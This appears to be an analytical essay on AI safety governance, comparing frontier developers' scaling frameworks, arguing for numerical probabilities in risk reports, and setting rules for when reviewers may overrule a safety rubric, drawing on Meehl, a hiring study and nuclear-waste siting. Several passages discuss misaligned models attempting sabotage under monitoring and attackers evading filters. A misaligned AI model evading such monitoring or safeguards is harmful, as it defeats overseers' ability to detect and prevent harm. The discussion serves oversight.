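| Anthropic | Supply evidence for an argument | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Benefits justify the remaining risk |
| OpenAI | Preset results signal that a model may have reached a threshold, and experts investigate | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
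| Google DeepMind | Preset alerts signal that a model may be close to a critical level | A company governance body | The safety case is adequate |

At all three companies, senior people consider test results and then make the decision. The companies differ mainly in what starts the inquiry. When a preset alert is triggered, staff must investigate even if they are busy or would prefer not to know, so the alert is worth keeping even if the test is too crude to settle the question. Anthropic could add such alerts without giving up written arguments.

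### The case against written standards

Words such as "strong", "adequate" and "sufficiently" are hard to enforce. Outsiders can catch a company that skips a test it promised to run, but they can hardly catch one that fails to make a strong argument if the company itself judges the argument's strength. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. The discretionary wording that SaferAI's researchers marked down, such as "we may consider", may also weaken laws like California's SB 53, because it leaves developers with fewer firm promises to break.

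Companies also assess themselves. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" for now, because outside review is required only under narrow conditions. Anthropic commissions a third party to check each year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Reviewers have worked under restrictions too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

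The loss of fixed commitments may matter most outside Anthropic. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that some will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without publishing anything like a Risk Report. They would have liked Anthropic to make more promises that don't depend on what its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

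Their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", but they later saw more in its favour. Risk Reports cover internal models and explain why the company went ahead, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. The old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. Using that clause would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Outsiders have gained information from the new policy and lost some leverage, though less than the old wording implied.

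Anthropic has since slowed down, though no commitment forced it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. This is evidence that a company can stop without a binding promise, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation on risk assessment, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies, in effect asking for some of the outside enforcement that Anthropic's policy lacks.

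### What readers take "very low" to mean

Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that this second rating went up, but not whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

People also interpret phrases about probability very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalls a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries read the UN climate panel's standard phrases in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). People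 tended to read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, but their readings were more accurate when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

Official definitions also differ. The climate panel uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%, while METR used it for a chance below 1% in the answer option it suggested for Anthropic's staff survey. This tenfold difference in thresholds matters a great deal when the risk is a global catastrophe.

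Vague words are especially risky in a long argument. In its August report, Anthropic claims that some kinds of catastrophic harm from misaligned models are "likely to be mitigated". The argument has four links. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would probably happen where the company monitors it, staff would probably detect at least one, and they would then probably prevent the harm. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, then:

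Chance that all four hold = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

If an argument depends on four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 81%. If each is 66% likely, the lowest probability that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls "likely", the chance is only 19%, which the panel would call "unlikely". A reader could therefore accept every claim as likely and still reject the conclusion, and without numbers neither the reader nor the writer would know why.

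### Rating each claim separately

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows one way to make an argument easier to criticise. METR picked out the main claims and gave each up to three ratings. Adequacy of information measures whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and left no gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour measures whether the reasoning supports the claim. Agreement measures whether METR believes the claim after considering all the evidence, including its own. METR uses "significant issue" for a problem that casts real doubt on all or part of a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

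| Claim (shortened) | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
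| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, it will need fuller reports | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR accepted the first and third claims but was uncertain about the second, which connects them. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, with evidence comparing AI research to fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An average of the ratings would have hidden that the second claim needed the most work.

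The format also lets a reviewer accept a conclusion while rejecting the evidence offered for it. Based on other evidence, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it called the report's own evidence inadequate. If METR had answered only "agree", the company might have repeated the same weak survey for its next model.

The ratings aren't fully independent, however. METR reserves "critical issue" for a flaw serious enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. It says it would probably have called some of the flaws critical without the outside evidence, so that evidence made Anthropic's reasoning look better than it was. Reviewers could avoid this by rating the reasoning before they consult any other evidence. The "sufficient" ratings for information also need a caveat. METR originally rated the miscounted survey answer a significant issue there and dropped the issue only because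 it expected a correction.

### The numbers to keep

A written argument should still include measurements and the size of each sample. In the verified access example, 3 of the 400 false applications (0.75%) got through, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%. If none had got through in a test of only 20, the result would look better, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

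The developer should also report how much activity each protection covers. If a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but runs on 90% of traffic, it stops about 89% of all dangerous requests when they are spread evenly across traffic. If attackers find the uncovered 10%, it may stop none. Coverage mattered in this way in the case of the contractor chats.

The main claim and each uncertain step in the argument need a probability, preferably given as a range with a reason. "Between 0.3% and 3%" is a wide range, but it excludes more than "low" does, and someone who thinks the chance is 10% will know that they disagree. The conditions that would change the conclusion also need numbers, such as the $1,000 price for a verified account.

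These probabilities will often be rough guesses, and printing them can make them look more precise than they are. But if a developer gives a 90% chance to each of 50 forecasts that it can later check, about five should turn out wrong. If 20 do, readers will know to trust the next report less, which they couldn't have worked out if the developer had only written "likely".

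## Deciding when qualitative review should overrule the score

A rubric's total score and a written argument will sometimes support different options. Going against the rubric's result is called an override. In other fields, formulas usually outperform experts, which is a reason to be cautious about letting experienced people decide when to override.

### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas made predictions about the same people, such as whether a student would do well or a released prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Meehl thought experts could be good at noticing relevant facts but were poor at combining them. An expert may weigh the same fact differently from one day to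 the next, while a formula always gives it the same weight.

Later research supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. In the rest, about half, the two were similarly accurate.

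The comparison is between ways of combining information, whatever its source. A formula can use an expert's ratings as inputs, as most rubrics do. The evidence is against letting the expert combine those ratings by intuition.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Those studies mostly compared experts with formulas. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines managers who could see a formula's result and overrule it. The managers worked at fifteen firms and were hiring for a routine service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red.

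The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which made it possible to compare workers hired with and without it. The test lengthened the time workers stayed by just over 25%, which matters in a job where the median worker left after 99 days.

The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired:

Exception rate = exceptions made ÷ most exceptions possible with those applicants and vacancies

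Across 445 managers, the exception rate averaged about 22%. Managers may make exceptions because they have useful private information or because they are biased, so the rate alone doesn't show whether exceptions help. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If most exceptions had reflected useful information, managers who made more of them should have hired better workers.

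Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. These green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them, and the yellow applicants stayed 12% longer. Green applicants stayed only 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, and that estimate was too imprecise to rely on. Exceptions didn't noticeably raise output per hour either, among the quarter of workers with output data.

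Hoffman and colleagues' study wasn't an experiment, and they couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because a green applicant turned the job down. The result held when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely. They also warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled and complex work.

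### How much of this applies to AI safety

The company that designed the hiring test matched applicants' answers with their later performance. Nobody can fit a safety rubric that way, because there is no dataset of past AI catastrophes to learn the weights from. The success of formulas at predicting grades or job tenure therefore doesn't show that a rubric with invented weights will beat a careful review.

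Feedback is also slow, and conditions change before it arrives. A firm learns within months whether a new worker has stayed, but a developer may never learn whether a safeguard prevented an attack. By the time the developer has a year of evidence, it will be protecting a different model. Tests can also stop being useful, as Anthropic's automated research tests did with Claude Opus 4.6.

These conditions weaken expert judgement as well. People who never learn whether their warnings were right have little chance to improve. The safety researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* agreed on barely half of all pairs. Doubts about the rubric are therefore a poor reason to trust intuition instead.

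Meehl's point about inconsistency probably applies to AI safety in full, since nothing about the subject makes people better at weighing six considerations in their heads. A little arithmetic shows how selective overrides have to be. For yes-or-no verdicts, let *q* be the share of overruled verdicts that were wrong:

Change in correct decisions = number of overrides × (2*q* − 1)

Suppose a rubric is right in 70 cases out of 100 and reviewers overrule 20 of its verdicts. If they choose those 20 at random, they can expect to correct 6 mistakes and reverse 14 correct verdicts, leaving 62 correct. Overruling improves the total only if more than half of the overruled verdicts were wrong. Reviewers can therefore improve on a rubric even if they are no more accurate than it overall, but they have to recognise where it fails.

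### The broken leg

Meehl gave an example of such a failure. A formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, based on facts such as age and academic subject. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg, and no sensible person would keep the 90% estimate.

Anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and the consequence is obvious even to people who like the formula. The formula leaves it out because broken legs are too rare to show up in the data. A feeling that this professor is tired has none of these features. Meehl worried that experts would see such exceptions too often and lose the benefit of the formula.

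AI safety has real examples of surprises that should overrule a score, such as the contractor chats that Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't cover. Nobody has counted such surprises, but they are probably more common in AI than in hiring for call centres, because the systems and the attackers keep changing.

### Hanford, last of five

The US government overrode a formal analysis on a much larger scale in 1986. It had to choose three of five candidate sites to study in detail for the country's first deep repository for high-level nuclear waste. The studies involved digging exploratory shafts, and *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) estimated their cost at up to $1 billion per site.

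The Department of Energy (1986) gave each site two scores. The score for the period before closure covered costs, deaths, and effects on the environment and local communities. The score for the period after closure covered how much radioactive material might escape over 100,000 years. The total was:

U = *k*₁ × (score before closure) + *k*₂ × (score after closure), with *k*₁ + *k*₂ = 1

Weiner and Quiggle later repeated the exercise with other people's values in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*. For the period before closure, they used values from 15 students instead of the five department managers who had supplied the originals. The sites the government chose are in bold.

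| Site | Rock | Before closure, department | After closure, department | Before closure, repeat | After closure, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yucca Mountain** | Tuff | 75.2 | 99.98 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| Richton Dome | Salt | 70.1 | 99.99 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| **Deaf Smith** | Salt | 66.9 | 99.98 | 70.3 | 84.1 |
| Davis Canyon | Salt | 61.3 | 99.99 | 55.8 | 86.2 |
| **Hanford** | Basalt | 48.5 | 99.76 | 57.7 | 82.2 |

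In the department's analysis, Hanford came last on both scores, so it ranked last under any weighting. In the repeat, it scored higher than Davis Canyon on the pre-closure measure but still trailed the other three sites on both scores, so no weighting could put it in the top three.

There was a respectable argument for choosing Hanford as a site to study. It was 26.7 points behind Yucca Mountain on the pre-closure score, where one point was worth $200 million. Hanford's extra cost of $4.38 billion therefore accounts for 21.9 points, or about four-fifths of the gap. But the government would pay most of that extra cost only if it built the repository there, so a ranking of places to build is an imperfect guide to which places to study.

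The Department of Energy also calculated the totals with equal costs for every site. The top three were then the sites the government chose, as long as the weight on the period after closure stayed below about 0.57. By the department's figures, that weight implies accepting about five cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. With a higher weight, Richton Dome replaced Hanford. When the department counted only health and safety, the three salt sites ranked highest at every weighting. Hanford's place on the shortlist therefore depended on its smaller effects on the environment and local communities.

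The better argument was about the three sites as a set. Suppose each site has a 30% chance of proving unsuitable. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 2.7%. If two of them are in salt and always fail together, the chance rises to 9%. The department's top three included two salt sites, and it could get three types of rock only by including Hanford. The analysis scored sites one at a time, so the scores left out the benefit of having different types of rock. The department warned in its foreword that the three best sites might not make the best combination.

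The process still looked suspicious. The Radioactive Exchange's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reported that the choice matched the preliminary one from 1984, even though the department had since adopted an entirely new method. If a site comes last under the new method and still gets chosen, people will reasonably ask whether any result could have changed the decision.

The department compared combinations of sites in a separate report. Its analysis would have been more convincing if it had treated combinations as the options from the start, which was practical because five sites allow only ten sets of three. Officials could then have stated how much they valued including a third type of rock before they knew which site that would favor.

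Congress narrowed the programme to Yucca Mountain in 1987. Weiner and Quiggle write that no methodical analysis supported that decision, which apparently rested on political feasibility alone.

### Two methods in Britain

The UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) planned to use both scoring and judgement to compare ways of managing the country's most hazardous waste, mainly long-term storage and deep burial. Specialists scored the options on a list of criteria, and committee members weighted the criteria. Members also made a holistic assessment, in which they compared and debated the options as wholes without adding up scores.

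Both methods favoured burial over indefinite storage. In July 2006 the committee recommended deep disposal, with secure storage until a repository was ready. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) includes an annex with more detail on how the committee assessed the options.

The agreement between the scores and the holistic assessment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same members did both, using much of the same research. If they had underestimated a danger, the mistake could have affected both results. The agreement would be stronger evidence if one group had set the weights and another had made the holistic assessment without seeing the totals. Explicit probabilities for the main uncertainties would also have helped.

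Even so, this arrangement was better than the American one. Because CoRWM had planned a holistic assessment, its members didn't need to invent a reason to use judgement if they disliked the total score. If the holistic assessment had disagreed with the scores, they would have had to look for a missing criterion, a bad weight or a weak argument.

### Taking precautions without proof

AI developers have also taken precautions that their evidence didn't prove necessary. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said it hadn't established that the model had passed the relevant threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models, but said it could no longer do so.

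Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. They had to map the likely threats, run tests, try to draw out dangerous abilities from versions without safety training, and forecast how much the results might improve. If they couldn't make that case, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

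Anthropic was therefore following its policy, even though it had no proof that a threshold had been crossed. A default like this is better than relying on an override, because nobody has to win an argument for disregarding a reassuring test score while colleagues wait to release a product. It also helped that Anthropic had already published its plans for these safeguards, including access controls, filters and monitoring, in October 2024.

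Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom the policy defines as those with lasting access to systems that process the model's weights, or the ability to request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been reasonable, but it deserves scrutiny because Anthropic loosened the standard just before having to meet it.

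OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards. It did this although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of High, which was that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

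Both decisions were defensible because a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. But both companies released their models on schedule with extra protection, so neither decision shows that a developer would be as cautious if caution meant holding a product back. Public evidence also can't show whether the safeguards stopped an attack.

Anthropic handled its research threshold differently in February 2026. After surveying its staff, it concluded that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but it didn't want to rely solely on that conclusion, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was a sensible response to doubt, and it completed some of the work that a crossing would have required. Under the default in its own policy, though, Anthropic could have declared a precautionary crossing, which would have given outsiders a clearer commitment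 to check.

### Grounds for an override

Nobody has tested an override procedure on AI safety decisions, so any proposal has to borrow from other fields. The table separates evidence from inference for each reason to overrule the score.

| Ground | What the reviewer has to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is missing | Others can check the fact, and it would change the choice by itself | Meehl's example; its use in AI is inference |
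| A test is invalid or saturated | The test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones | Direct evidence from Opus 4.6 |
| The gap is smaller than the error | Reasonable changes to scores or weights reverse the order | Arithmetic |
| An option falls below a floor | A good total hides an unacceptable weakness | A value judgement that people should make in advance |
| Someone has gamed the score | The score rose without a matching improvement in what it measures | Inference from incentives |

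The right response depends on the reason for doubting the score. A fact missing from the score may reverse the choice. If the test is saturated, the developer has no measurement and should find other evidence or fall back on its default for doubtful cases. If the gap between two options is smaller than the error, they are tied, and choosing the lower-scoring one hardly counts as an override. If the score was gamed, the developer needs a new measurement, because a manipulated score doesn't show how bad the option is.

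Reviewers can use their experience to decide where to look, but to overrule the score they need to find something that others can examine. This requirement will sometimes prevent reviewers from acting on a correct hunch. The hiring study suggests that the loss is worth accepting, but it is limited evidence here because its managers were choosing people for routine jobs.

If reviewers keep overruling the score for the same reason, the developer should change the rubric to account for it. Hanford's advantage, that it offered a third type of rock, was foreseeable, so the analysis should have included it. Reviewers should overrule the score only for considerations that the rubric's designers couldn't reasonably have included.

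### Making overrides hard to abuse

The order of work matters as much as the grounds for overruling the score. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend the mediating assessments protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). A group first decides which aspects of the decision to assess. People then gather facts and rate each aspect independently of the others. The group discusses its overall judgement, and allows intuition into it, only after the ratings are finished.

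The idea of delaying intuition goes back to Kahneman's work on interviews for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time, before giving an overall intuitive rating. These interviews predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old ones, and the intuitive rating did about as well as the average of the six scores. But the army could compare its ratings with how thousands of soldiers later performed. Extending the method to AI safeguards is an inference, though it takes little effort to try. A rubric already includes the separate assessments, so the developer only has to stop people announcing a favourite before the scores are in.

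The reviewer should then write down the reason for the override, the evidence, and what would prove the decision wrong. Someone whose pay or reputation doesn't depend on the result should decide whether to override the score. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the executives who decided on both the threshold and the release only had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a weaker check than requiring their agreement.

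Overrides that accept more risk should face a higher bar. If missing a danger is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, a reviewer can overrule a reassuring score by showing that the chance of danger exceeds about 9%. To overrule an alarming score, the reviewer has to show that the option is at least about 91% likely to be safe.

An override meant to reduce risk still needs a written reason and a review date, because a team that dislikes a rival's design could call its objection a precaution. Even a sincere precaution can do harm, for example by blocking vaccine researchers.

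The last safeguard is an audit. Hoffman and colleagues could learn whether exceptions helped because they had about 91,000 hires made after the test was introduced. A developer will have far fewer cases. If its overrides were right 60% of the time, it would need about 200 of them, or 20 years' worth at ten a year, to reliably distinguish that rate from chance.

Auditors should therefore check whether the stated fact was true, whether the reviewer's short-term predictions came true, and whether most overrides favour an earlier release, because they can see these things sooner. They should also check what happened to the rule afterwards.

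In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and left basic techniques out of some tests, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the deadline to six months. The disclosure was useful, but Anthropic relaxed a rule it had broken after judging for itself that the breach was harmless. An outside auditor could at least have tested that judgment.

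### Applying the procedure to 3.7 against 3.6

In the safeguards example, verified access leads data removal by 0.1, but a one-point change in a single score could reverse that lead, so the developer should record a tie. Nobody needs permission to choose data removal instead, because a lead that small doesn't decide between the two.

The developer then checks the other grounds for overruling the score. If the decision covers model theft, the developer should add it as a criterion and rescore all three designs, rather than raise theft only against a design it dislikes. Filters score below the minimum for resistance, so they can't be the only safeguard.

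Now suppose the head of product wants to use filters alone because customers complain about identity checks. The usefulness scores already reflect those complaints. Using filters alone is also riskier, so the head of product would have to be at least 91% sure that filters are safe enough. Customer complaints are not evidence of that, so the decider should refuse.

A different fact could justify an override even if verified access led by two points. Suppose hackers have broken into the company that runs the identity checks and can approve their own applications. Anyone can confirm the breach, and the scores don't account for it because they rate the design as planned. The developer should suspend verified access that day and write up the reasons afterwards.

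Without such a fact, the choice between the two leading designs is a judgement. The person deciding, who worked on neither design, might release the model with verified access and start retraining it without the dangerous material. They would record that the scores were tied, that combining the two protects the model sooner than data removal alone, and that someone who stole the current version could still misuse it.

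It would also include predictions that a skilled test team will need more than a month to get around the checks and that the retrained model will be ready within eight months. If the test team succeeds in a week, the developer closes access without waiting for another round of scoring. If the retraining is late, an auditor asks whether anyone still intends to finish it.
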